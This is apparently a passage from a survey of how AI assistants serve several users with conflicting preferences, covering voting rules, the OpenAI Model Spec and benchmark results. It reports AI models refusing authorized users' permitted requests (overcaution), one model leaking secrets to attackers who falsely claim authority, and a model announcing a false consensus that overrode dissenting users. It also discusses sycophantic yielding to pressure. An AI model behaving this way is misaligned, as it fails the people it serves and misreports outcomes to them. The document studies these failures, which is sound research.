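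This guarantee limits *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total a procedure achieves. Fickinger and colleagues give a bound of order √(M log M), building on a voting rule by Craig Boutilier and others that later papers call the *harmonic rule*. The rule chooses at random half the time and by points the other half.

The bound has a short proof if each person's utilities add up to 1. A person's k-th choice is worth at most 1/k to them, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much. An option's total utility is therefore at most its points. Let W be the best total, N the number of people, M the number of options, and H the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. A random choice has an expected total of N/M. A draw by points selects the best option with probability at least W/(N × H), so its expected total is at least W²/(N × H). The rule's expected total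 is at least the average of these two numbers, and the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, which here is W/√(M × H). The distortion is therefore at most √(M × H), or about 2.3 for three options, 5.4 for ten and 23 for a hundred.

In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) compare this rule with others and introduce the stable lottery rule. The figure for choosing a random person's favourite comes from *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023).

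| Rule | What people report | Is honesty always best? | Order of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | Favourite | No | M² |
| A random person's favourite | Favourite | Yes | M^1.5 |
| Harmonic rule | Ranking | Yes | √(M log M) |
| Stable lottery rule | Ranking | No | √M |

No rule that uses only rankings and always rewards honesty can achieve a lower order of distortion than the harmonic rule. Dropping the honesty requirement reduces distortion only by a factor of √(log M).

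The harmonic rule encourages honesty without a penalty for lying. Each person hands out the same fixed set of points, and an option's chance of winning is proportional to the points it gets. Whatever the others do, it is best to give the most points to one's favourite, the next most to one's second choice, and so on. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem of 1978, because the rule amounts to drawing a person at random and then drawing an option from that person's ranking. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) traces the result that such point-voting schemes encourage honesty to work by Gibbard and Salvador Barberà in the late 1970s. A team could therefore type in their rankings, which is much easier than experiencing every option once, including the ones they hate.

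Learning by demonstration even opens a loophole here. In the last round, Ana can pick A again instead of C. She loses nothing because C is worth nothing to her, but C ends up with a third of a point less. If the robot then chooses an option at random, with chances proportional to points, A's chance rises from 36% to 40%. The robot can prevent this by dividing any points a person leaves unused among the options that person hasn't picked.

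### What an honest ranking leaves out

Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, give a simple case in which honest rankings can lead to a poor choice. Half of a group prefers option *a* and half prefers *b*, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. But the people who prefer *a* value both options at about 1/2, while the others value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0. Choosing *a* therefore achieves about a third of the total value of choosing *b*. Penalizing lies wouldn't prevent this loss, because everyone ranked the options honestly.

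The guarantees also depend on scaling each person's utilities to add up to 1, which assumes a way to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's. Ebadian and colleagues point out that without some scaling like this, no rule based on rankings has a better order of distortion than choosing at random, because some people may care a great deal and others hardly at all.

The obvious response is to ask people for numbers. According to Ebadian and colleagues, asking each person a few such questions, on the order of (log M)², is enough to keep the distortion below a constant, but this result assumes that people answer honestly. Filos-Ratsikas (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, proves that without payments, no procedure that makes honesty optimal can guarantee 94% of the best total, even if it asks for numbers. Asking for numbers can still help a little. With three options, he finds that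 the best procedure in which one randomly chosen person picks from a menu of lotteries beats every ranking-based procedure that makes honesty optimal.

### When lying is cheap, or cheap for some

Most people tell an assistant what they want by typing it, and Ben can type "Not Wednesday" just as easily when it is false as when it is true. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the human's messages this way in an assistance game with one human. Cheap talk is harmless in that game because the human and the assistant share a goal, but Ben shares his assistant with Ana, and his β is close to zero.

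A designer could attach a consequence to the message. If Ben says he can't do Wednesday at noon, the assistant could block that hour in his calendar for everything else. This would deter someone who merely prefers another day from falsely saying they're unavailable, unless they had no plans for Wednesday.

That difference between people is a separate problem, because the proofs hold only if everyone's β is high. In the meetings example, suppose Ana's β is still 1 but Ben minds his own long meetings less, with a β of 0.25. He now runs his for 63 minutes and she runs hers for 23, so the shared meetings last about 43 minutes instead of 40. The compromise has moved towards Ben because he minds exaggerating less, not because he cares more about the shared meetings. He might even leave his own meetings early and let his staff sit through the rest, in which case his lie would burden them instead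 of him.

### Would work accounts have saved Tay?

Fickinger and colleagues apply the collegial idea to Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. They argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter accounts, since abusive messages would then have hurt the sender.

Requiring a work account probably would have reduced the abuse. But the theorem requires that an honest demonstration serve its maker best, and people using a work account can be penalised for whatever their employer dislikes, sincere or not. They would have written blandly, and Tay would have learned how people talk when their boss can read it. According to the paper, the pranksters wanted offensive entertainment, while Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person. To that extent, the pranksters' messages honestly showed what they enjoyed, and the open question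 was whose wishes Tay should serve. Limiting each person's influence would deal more directly with the number of messages.

### Paying for influence

Gibbard's theorems don't cover procedures that can charge people money. The standard one is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, in which the group chooses the option with the highest total reported value and each person pays for the loss their presence causes the others.

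If Ana and Ben report honestly, option B has the highest total value. Without Ana, Ben would have had C, worth 0.6 to him instead of 0.4, so she pays the 0.2 he loses and ends up with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If she claims that A is worth 2 to her, A wins and Ben gets nothing, so she pays 0.6 for an option that is really worth 0.6 to her and ends up with 0. Honesty is best for her whatever Ben reports, and the group gets the compromise that the ranking algorithm usually missed.

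*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends these payments to a company that trains one language model for several customers. It shows that if the company maximises total reported welfare without charging for influence, honest reporting is usually not a customer's best strategy. The payments make honest reporting the best strategy, and it remains nearly the best when the reports contain errors.

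VCG charges people for exactly the harm they do, whereas the task determines the collegial cost. But VCG assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, so a rich principal can buy influence that a poor one can't afford. The payments also have to go to someone outside the group, because returning them could restore the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues say financial incentives are often impractical, and coworkers probably wouldn't pay a fee for every meeting slot. Payments are more plausible between companies that commission a shared model.

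### Limiting what people may want

The theorems also stop applying if a designer can rule out some preferences in advance. With *single-peaked* preferences, everyone has an ideal point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences about meeting length are often single-peaked. Suppose Ana wants 30 minutes, Carla 35 and Ben 50, and the assistant takes the median, 35. If Ben claims to want 100, the median is still 35. He could change it only by claiming to want less than 35, which would move it further from the 50 he wants.

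This works at β = 0, so typed wishes are enough. It fails for meeting times if Ana likes early mornings and late afternoons but hates noon, because her preferences have two peaks. Fickinger and colleagues expect rewards in most real tasks to have several peaks.

The median rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose for raters is related to this one, and is applied to each feature of an answer. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each rater compares more answers. But the guaranteed welfare approaches the optimum only as the number of raters grows too, so the rule suits a company with thousands of raters much better than a team of three.

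### Assistance games since 2020

The collegial bounds seem to have had no direct successor, and theorists have mostly continued to study one human who shares the robot's goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales this one-human version up to a Minecraft-like building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated interactions. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Neither paper deals with a human who wants to mislead the assistant.

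Research on strategic behavior has mainly examined ratings and votes, where a report has no value to the person who makes it. Yang and colleagues test assistants with several users but leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

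## How deployed group assistants handle users who disagree

A *group assistant* is an AI assistant that several people use in one shared conversation or workspace. OpenAI has built two kinds: group chats inside ChatGPT, which it is now shutting down, and agents that answer in Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI's published order of authority puts all users at the same level, so it can't settle a dispute between Ana and Ben. Muses-Bench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, mostly tests whether models obey a ranking of users or a list of permissions, neither of which exists for Ana and Ben.

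### Group chats in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot of the feature in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, the company began offering it to logged-in users worldwide. OpenAI's suggested uses included finding a restaurant to suit everyone's tastes and settling a friendly debate with an "impartial referee".

An assistant helping a group choose a restaurant could aim for the highest total, the highest product or the best result for the worst-off person. Each of these goals selected a different plan in the example of project plans X, Y and Z, and OpenAI didn't specify which one the assistant should use. Users could give it custom instructions for each group, but the announcement has no rule for members who want different instructions. Members could remove anyone from a chat except its creator, but OpenAI didn't describe the creator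 as having any similar privilege over the assistant's answers.

ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat or form new memories from it. This protected privacy, but if Ana got her choice of restaurant today, the assistant couldn't give Ben his next month in return unless someone brought it up. It also couldn't settle a bet between them that ran over several chats, because Critch's rule needs the full history of observations.

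The assistant followed the conversation and decided when to reply, though anyone could prompt an answer by mentioning it. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, it would stay out of an argument about dinner until someone brought it in. Whoever brought it in could also frame the question, and "Find us a good sushi place" leaves much less room for Ben's tastes than "find us somewhere we'd all like".

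Each reply counted toward the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was responding to, and that person's subscription affected which model wrote it. So even in a group, OpenAI assigned every reply to one person. It did set one rule in advance for the whole group. If any member was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone. This rule gave the youngest member's needs priority over the other members' combined preferences.

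According to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI stopped letting users create or join group chats on July 9, 2026. Existing chats stayed active for a time before becoming read-only. OpenAI said it wanted a simpler product and was still exploring ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. This explanation doesn't indicate how well the assistant had handled disagreements.

### Agents in Slack

Businesses can still bring ChatGPT into a shared conversation through *workspace agents*, which their staff set up for particular jobs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes*, once someone mentions an agent in a Slack thread, it can also answer relevant follow-up messages if its creator allows this. The creator also chooses the agent's model and reasoning effort. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to control which roles may publish agents, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT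 Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

These settings give some people more influence than others before any disagreement starts. Suppose Ana creates a scheduling agent and tells it during set-up that the team prefers mornings. Ben later asks in the thread for Friday at four. Ana's preference is part of the agent's set-up, while Ben's request is one message in a conversation. If Ben's role doesn't allow him to publish agents, he also can't set up a competing one for the team.

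### One level for all users

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a *chain of command* for reconciling conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. Each instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

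OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels of authority introduced in September 2025, from highest to lowest, as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No conversation can override a Root-level rule. If a developer tells a scheduling assistant to book only between nine and five, and Ben asks for Thursday at 18:00, the developer's instruction takes priority. But if Ana asks for Monday and Ben asks for Friday, both requests are at the User level, so the order doesn't rank them.

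A developer could fill the gap by instructing the assistant to let Ana decide the dates, but someone outside the conversation would then have to choose who gets that authority. If the software passes on the settings of Ana's Slack agent as a developer's instruction, her preference for mornings outranks Ben's request even though nobody decided it should.

A message's authority also depends on how it reaches the assistant. An October 2025 update clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent. If Ana asks her assistant to read a Slack thread with a search tool, Ben's "Not Wednesday" arrives as tool output and carries authority only as far as it serves Ana's purposes. If Ben types the same words into a conversation he shares with the assistant, he is a user like her.

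OpenAI lists four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The changes it describes cover subjects including agents that act in the world, users' well-being, teenagers and false premises. None concerns conversations with several users, although group chats launched and began to shut down during that period.

### What training does with a split opinion

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who sent each message within the single user role: a phrase such as "Ana says", a name followed by a colon, and XML tags around each message. Whether secrets stayed hidden from the right people depended much more on the model than on the type of label.

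Training is harder to adjust. Suppose many raters compare the same two replies, one proposing Monday and the other Friday, and a share p of them prefer Monday. Under the standard model of raters' choices, the difference between the two replies' scores that fits these choices best is

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If three-quarters of the raters prefer Monday, the score d is about 1.1. If they are evenly split, d is zero, whether they disagree bitterly or don't care about the day and pick at random.

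Standard training provides no rule for resolving conflicts between users, so Yang and colleagues predict that models may favor assertive wording, roles that appear often, or whichever account dominates the conversation. Their benchmark wasn't designed to test this prediction. A model could still learn to handle conflicts if its training data contained conversations among several named people, with good answers.

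### Obeying a ranking

Muses-Bench takes the idea of several principals from the multi-principal assistance game, but fixes their utilities and weights in advance instead of making the assistant learn them. The assistant should maximise the weighted sum of these utilities using only actions that an explicit policy permits.

In the instruction-following task, the policy ranks users strictly, so no benefit to a lower-ranked user, however large, can justify overriding a conflicting request from a higher-ranked one. The assistant should still carry out every request that doesn't conflict. If Ana outranked Ben, such a policy would choose Monday at ten over Monday at eight, because Ana gets 10 either way and Ben gets 3 instead of 0. It would never choose Wednesday, which gives them 7 each.

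In one part of the task, models choose which requests to accept in 304 scenarios with two to ten users. The score, from 0 to 100, falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9, and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half of the requests that the assistant could have satisfied together, and found the complete correct set in 11% of scenarios. Its unnecessary refusals fail even the weak standard of Pareto optimality, because refusing a request that conflicts with nothing helps nobody.

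In the other part, models must carry out the requests in a single reply. One user might want a report of under 100 words and another an analysis of over 500. A program calculates the percentage of valid constraints that the reply meets, and the table shows this figure.

| Model | Requests agree | Requests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
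| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably respect authority when users' requests conflict. But the two columns come from different scenarios, and the requests in the second may simply be harder. Yang and colleagues check this in an appendix by showing each of four older models only one user's request. For the conflicting scenarios, that request comes from a top-ranked user, so the model should have followed it anyway.

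| Model | Agreeing requests, all users | Agreeing requests, one user | Conflicting requests, all users | Conflicting requests, top user alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

With all users present, GPT-5.2 scores 11 points lower on conflicting requests than on agreeing ones. With only one user, and so no disagreement, it still scores 9 points lower, so most of its loss seems to come from harder requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does worse when it sees only the top user's request. But when the other users are removed, the loss disappears for Qwen3-30B and shrinks from about 18 points to 6 for GPT-4o-mini. Conflict between users therefore hurts some models and not others. The appendix has no such check for GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol or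 Qwen3.5-397B, so their losses of 3 to 10 points may also come partly from harder requests.

Spelling out the ranking didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a register of everyone's identity and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score on conflicting requests rose 7.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell 5.8. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

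Another test is more relevant to users of equal standing. Yang and colleagues showed the users' job titles but gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, and told the model that authority came from owning the task. Three of the models scored about the same as when titles and authority matched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests it partly relied on seniority despite being explicitly told not to. If Ben is a director and Ana an intern, and nobody has said whose view should count for more, such a model might well side with Ben. The experiment didn't test that case, because every scenario ranked the users by authority.

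### When someone falsely claims authority

The second task uses a list of permissions instead of a ranking. The assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and knows who may see it. Other users try to get the information by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or role-playing. *Privacy* measures how often the assistant refuses them, and *utility* measures how often it gives authorized users what they ask for.

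| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol protects secrets almost perfectly but fails authorized users about four times in ten. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falls from 99.7 to 91.1 by the tenth round of conversation. A one-round test would therefore be misleading for an assistant that stays in a team's channel for months.

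Yang and colleagues also reran the conversations on four models with only one person speaking. All four models served authorized users better when no one else was in the conversation. GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 60.3 to 99.5. The researchers infer that models refuse too much when an attacker is present. A false claim of authority can therefore harm the person who really has that authority, even if the assistant doesn't believe the claim.

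GPT-5.2 leaked secrets in 32% of conversations with a lone attacker, but in none where authorized users were present. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B also leaked more to lone attackers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less. A company that tests its assistant with one person at a time could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well it keeps secrets in a group.

### Scheduling for people with equal weight

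The meeting task comes closest to Ana and Ben's situation, because everyone who must attend has the same weight. In half of its 216 scenarios, the simulated users state their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3, the best model on this task, succeeded in 85.2% of the first kind and 75.0% of the second, or 80.1% overall.

Success means finding a time that every required person can attend. If Ana and Ben are free at all the times in their table, booking either Ana's favourite slot or Ben's counts as a success. A second measure, *normalized utility*, divides the assistant's total utility by the highest total possible. With Ana and Ben's numbers, and the client attending on Wednesday, the highest total is 14. Monday at ten would score 13/14, or 93%, although Ana gets 10 and Ben only 3. An assistant that chose this slot every week would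 do well on both measures while favouring Ana.

Most failures in this task seem to come from the difficulty of keeping track of several people who speak for themselves, rather than from difficult trade-offs. When Yang and colleagues gave four models the same calendars and requirements, but with a single organizer who answered for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, even though the possible meeting times hadn't changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had all the availability at the start. Success also fell as groups grew from two people to twenty.

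A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the simulated users. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the success rates of the three assistants they retested fell by 3 to 28 points. GLM-5.3's 80.1% success rate is therefore useful for comparing it with other models, but not for predicting how often it would succeed in a real office.

### The first, the loudest or the majority

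One transcript from the meeting task shows an assistant overriding a minority. Llama-3-70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people, and four of them accepted. Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00 that day, and Rupert said he could only manage 11:00 or 14:00. The assistant announced a consensus, thanked Oliver for being flexible, told Rupert that 10:30 worked for him as well, and booked it.

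This looks like majority rule, but the assistant could equally be sticking to its own first proposal. Yang and colleagues describe the behaviour as premature commitment, in which the model ends the conversation before finding a time that works. One transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Testing whether a model favours the first speaker would require changing who speaks first while keeping everyone's preferences the same, and the three tasks don't measure this.

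The access-control task provides a little more evidence about the effect of insistence. Pressuring the assistant didn't change the results much compared with the other conditions, including the one with no attack. But the assistant had an explicit list of permissions in that task, which gave it a reason to ignore an insistent user. When Ana and Ben disagree about a date, neither is breaking a rule, so the assistant has no such reason to discount the one who insists more.

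*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies pressure on an agent that talks to someone else on behalf of a single principal. In one example, the agent is selling a used car for an owner who won't accept less than $12,000 and wants to keep that figure private. The buyer asks for the lowest price, then offers $11,500 and threatens to leave. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in, or becomes so guarded that it refuses the owner's own reasonable requests.

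Nine of the 13 models tested failed in at most about 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing their own principal. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate with companies by phone on behalf of users, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

Li and Shi link giving in under pressure to *sycophancy*, a tendency to defer to the current speaker that models acquire when trained on human preferences. In a shared conversation, this tendency would favour whoever spoke last or most often. That is a reasonable worry about Ana and Ben's assistant, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the agent is supposed to put the seller's interests first and the buyer isn't one of its principals. An assistant that learned this kind of loyalty and applied it to Ana would treat Ben as an opponent.

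Some of Li and Shi's test cases involve a mediator or a human-resources officer who deals with several people. These cases test whether the agent keeps third parties' confidences, not whether it settles a dispute fairly.

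## Applying the models to one shared team assistant

Ana and Ben share an assistant that chooses the features for the next release of their software. It can pick Ana's preferred set, Ben's preferred set, or a mix of the two. Ana values her own set at 10, the mixed set at 6 and Ben's set at 0. Ben's values mirror hers. Before the assistant chooses, the team runs a load test to see whether the servers can cope with a busy day. All three sets put the same strain on the servers, so the result doesn't affect the value of any of them. Ana thinks the servers have an 80% chance of passing, and Ben thinks they have a 30% chance.

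### Four rules for the same choice

| Rule | After a pass | After a failure | Ana expects, by her 80% | Ben expects, by his 30% | Ana and Ben at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has precedence | Ana's set | Ana's set | 10 | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Equal fixed weights | Mixed set | Mixed set | 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Shifting weights, equal at the start | Ana's set | Ben's set | 8 | 7 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| Averaged beliefs, equal fixed weights | Mixed set | Mixed set | 6 | 6 | 6 and 6 |

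Precedence is the right rule if the team has put Ana in charge of features. The assistant can't work that out from anyone's utilities or forecasts, so someone has to tell it.

With equal fixed weights, the mixed set scores higher, 12 to 10. The product and maximin rules would also select it, so Ana and Ben don't need to agree on which of these rules to use.

The shifting rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the result. After a pass, the weights are proportional to 0.8 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben. Ana's set then scores 8, the mixed set 6.6 and Ben's set 3. After a failure, the weights are proportional to 0.2 and 0.7, and the scores, in the same order, are 2, 5.4 and 7.

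Ana and Ben each prefer this policy to the mixed set, given their own beliefs. But Ana gains from it only if the chance of a pass is above 60%, and Ben only if it is below 40%. At 55%, the average of their forecasts, both do worse than with the mixed set. No single forecast could make both of them want the policy, so their agreement is spurious.

Averaging their beliefs makes no difference here because the test doesn't affect the value of any set. Averaging would matter if the assistant had to choose before the test and a failure would be worse for one of them than for the other.

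Under the shifting rule, the assistant abandons the mixed set only when one person's share of the weight exceeds 60%. If Ana's forecast were 60% and Ben's 50%, her share would be 55% after a pass and 44% after a failure, so the assistant would choose the mixed set both times. A better compromise can also remove the bet. If the mixed set were worth 8 to each of them, the assistant would choose it even with the original forecasts, because it would beat the best alternative by 8.8 to 8 after a pass and by 7.2 to 7 after a failure.

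### When the test matters to the product

Now suppose that Ana's set strains the servers more than the other two sets do. After a pass, it is worth 10 to Ana and 3 to Ben. After a failure, it would run slowly, so it is worth 7 to Ana and nothing to Ben.

| Total value | Ana's set | Mixed set | Ben's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| After a failure | 7 | 12 | 10 |

With equal fixed weights, the assistant picks Ana's set after a pass and the mixed set after a failure. It does the same if it averages their beliefs. The result changes what a set is worth, but not how much each person counts. After a pass, Ben gets 3 instead of the 6 he would get from the mixed set, but the assistant can justify this to him by pointing out that Ana gains 4 and he loses 3. He can still object that her units aren't comparable with his.

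An assistant following the shifting rule can use the result in the same way. If Ana and Ben had the same forecast, the weights wouldn't change and the assistant would make the same two choices. It also makes those choices if the forecasts are 60% and 50%. If they are 80% and 30%, the rule adds a bet on the result, so after a failure the assistant picks Ben's set instead of the mixed one.

Under strict precedence, the result does not change the assistant's choice, because Ana still values her own set at 7 and the mixed set at 6. The assistant would switch only if a failure lowered Ana's value for her own set below 6.

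### Is the dispute about facts or values?

The assistant can tell the two versions of the case apart by asking both Ana and Ben, "Would the test result change how much you want any of these sets?" In the first version both answer no, and the assistant can leave their forecasts out of the decision. In the second both answer yes, and the assistant needs the best forecast it can get if it has to choose before the test.

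This step relies on the result that weights stay fixed when the principals agree about what the agent will observe. When they do agree, any remaining conflict is about values. The question is an inference from the models, and none of the studies below tested it. It may fail if people's wishes influence their forecasts, for example if Ana is confident about the servers because she wants the demanding set.

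*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses language models to extract the reasoning behind people's opinions. It explains that critical tests can settle differences in belief, data can clear up differences over facts, and translation can resolve differences in definition, but none of these works on a difference in values. *TruthSplit* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort disagreements into conflicts over values, definitions, assumptions and priorities. Such a tool might detect that Ana and Ben mean different things by a "pass".

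Some evidence suggests that an assistant can help with disputes of fact. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. In 92 of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. The model had no information about the candidates beyond what members wrote. All three members chose the right candidate in 52 of these 92 groups, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without the model.

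In an earlier and larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. A language model got them to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator's design may explain its better result. Their task may also have made it easier for a facilitator to help, because the members did not all start out favouring the same wrong candidate.

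Critch and Russell asked for methods that help principals share information until they either agree or reach a lasting disagreement. These facilitators are a modest start. But in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, everyone in a group earned the same bonus for the right answer, so nobody had a reason to withhold a fact. Ben has a reason to withhold one if he has seen the servers struggle and hopes to win a bet on the test.

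Disputes about values look harder to resolve. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. Language models that guided the discussion did not significantly increase agreement. Agreement was already high without them, which left little room for improvement, and the groups had only five minutes per discussion. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that an assistant can persuade Ana and Ben to want the same features.

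### Asking how much each person cares

The assistant can't learn from team members' favourites alone that the mixed set is a good compromise, so it has to ask how much each option matters to them. The same problem arises with the levers in Fickinger and colleagues' example.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested something close to this. In their experiment, 164 people played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. Each seller first divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's bad review, the seller's bad review and an apology. Each dispute had no mediator, a novice human mediator or a language model mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

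The language model suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, and the human novices at 7% of theirs. When the two sides cared about different issues, the model's disputes also tended to end with a higher joint score than those with a human mediator, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The parties walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. A language model also played every buyer, so the experiment doesn't show how an AI mediator would do between two people.

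The assistant could look for trade-offs by asking Ana and Ben about single features instead of whole sets. If Ana cares most about speed and Ben about reports, a mixed set with both might be worth 8 to each instead of 6. They would then have no reason to bet on the test, as in the first version of the case.

People's answers about their priorities may be unreliable even when they are honest. Hale and Gratch asked the sellers for their priorities again after the conversation, and the two sets of answers correlated only moderately (0.58). An assistant that asks once and uses the same numbers all year assumes that the answers are more stable than these sellers' were over one conversation.

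People may also exaggerate their preferences, and how well that works depends on how the assistant asks for them. Suppose Ana and Ben each divide 100 points among the three sets. If both answer honestly, in proportion to their utilities, the mixed set gets 75 points and each of the other sets gets 62.5. If only Ana exaggerates, by putting all 100 points on her own set, it gets 100 and wins. If both do this, their favourites tie, and a coin toss between the two sets is worth 5 to each person, less than the mixed set.

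Suppose the assistant asks each of them to score their best set 10, their worst set 0 and the third in between. The lowest score Ana can give the mixed set is 0. If Ben is honest, that score makes her set tie with his, and the coin toss is again worth less to her than the mixed set. So honesty is better for her here, although Gibbard's theorems rule out a scale that works this well in every case. She gives up nothing by reporting a false score, so the assistant can't rely on demonstrations that require a sacrifice to keep her honest.

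Someone must also choose a rule for combining the answers. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) let a language model choose the rule separately for each group and asked 284 people to judge the resulting recommendations. The participants found these fairer than recommendations made by majority rule. The study measured perceived fairness, so it doesn't show whether people would answer honestly under such a system. Ana and Ben would also have trouble checking a rule that can change from one decision to the next, unless the assistant told them beforehand which rule it would use.

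### Offering a conditional plan

If Ana and Ben still disagree about the test after sharing what they know, the assistant could offer them the bet openly. It might say: "If the test passes, I'll ship Ana's set. If it fails, I'll ship Ben's. If either of you says no, I'll ship the mixed set." This offer is based on the theorem that fixed weights can leave both principals worse off, judged by their own beliefs, and on Critch and Russell's suggestion that explicit bets could make contracts more attractive.

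The plan has the advantage that nobody has to report a forecast. Under the shifting rule, Ana could gain from a false forecast, as Alice could with the cake. By claiming to be only 50% sure of a pass, she would raise her expectation from 8 to 9.2 and lower Ben's from 7 to 4.2. When each of them can only accept or refuse a fixed plan, with a fixed alternative, neither gains by answering falsely. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because the procedure has only two possible results. The advantage disappears if the assistant responds to a refusal with a better offer, because they could then gain by refusing.

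The assistant should ask for consent only after the discussion. If the discussion brings their forecasts to 60% and 50%, Ana is indifferent to the plan, and Ben will refuse it because he expects only 5 from it.

Negotiators already use plans of this kind. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation says on its *contingent contract* page that different predictions often lead to impasse, and it recommends a contract that bets on them. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) ran two experiments on when people think of such contracts. They argue in *It's a Bet!* that negotiators are less likely to think of one when their concern for the relationship and the pressure to account for the outcome are out of balance. An assistant could suggest a plan that neither person had thought of, but both experiments predate such assistants. No one has tested whether teams would accept a bet proposed by an AI system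 and still be content after losing it.

The assumption that the loser will keep to the deal is the most likely to fail. As with the cake and the chore, it is safer to keep the bet out of the shared work. The assistant could ship the mixed set whatever the result, and whoever was wrong about the test could cover an on-call weekend for the other. If this favour lowers one person's utility by 4 and raises the other's by 4, Ana expects 8.4 and Ben 7.6 by their own beliefs, which is more than each expects from the bet on features.

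### Keeping forecasts apart from priorities

The assistant should trust a person's forecasts more if they have a good forecasting record, but it should give their wishes more weight only if everyone has agreed to that. Suppose the assistant follows the shifting rule and the test passes. Ana's share of the weight rises from 50% to 73%. If the assistant keeps that share for the following release, with the same values and no new test, it will choose Ana's set again, and Ben will have lost two releases because of one forecast. He could have foreseen this if he had agreed to a policy that covered both releases, but without any agreement he would just find that the assistant now tends to side with Ana.

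Alternatively, the record can affect only the assistant's predictions. This happens when the assistant averages Ana's and Ben's priors and keeps the weights on their wishes fixed. They then get 6 each, instead of the 8 and 7 they expected from the bet. A team that understands the bet and wants it can still choose the conditional plan.

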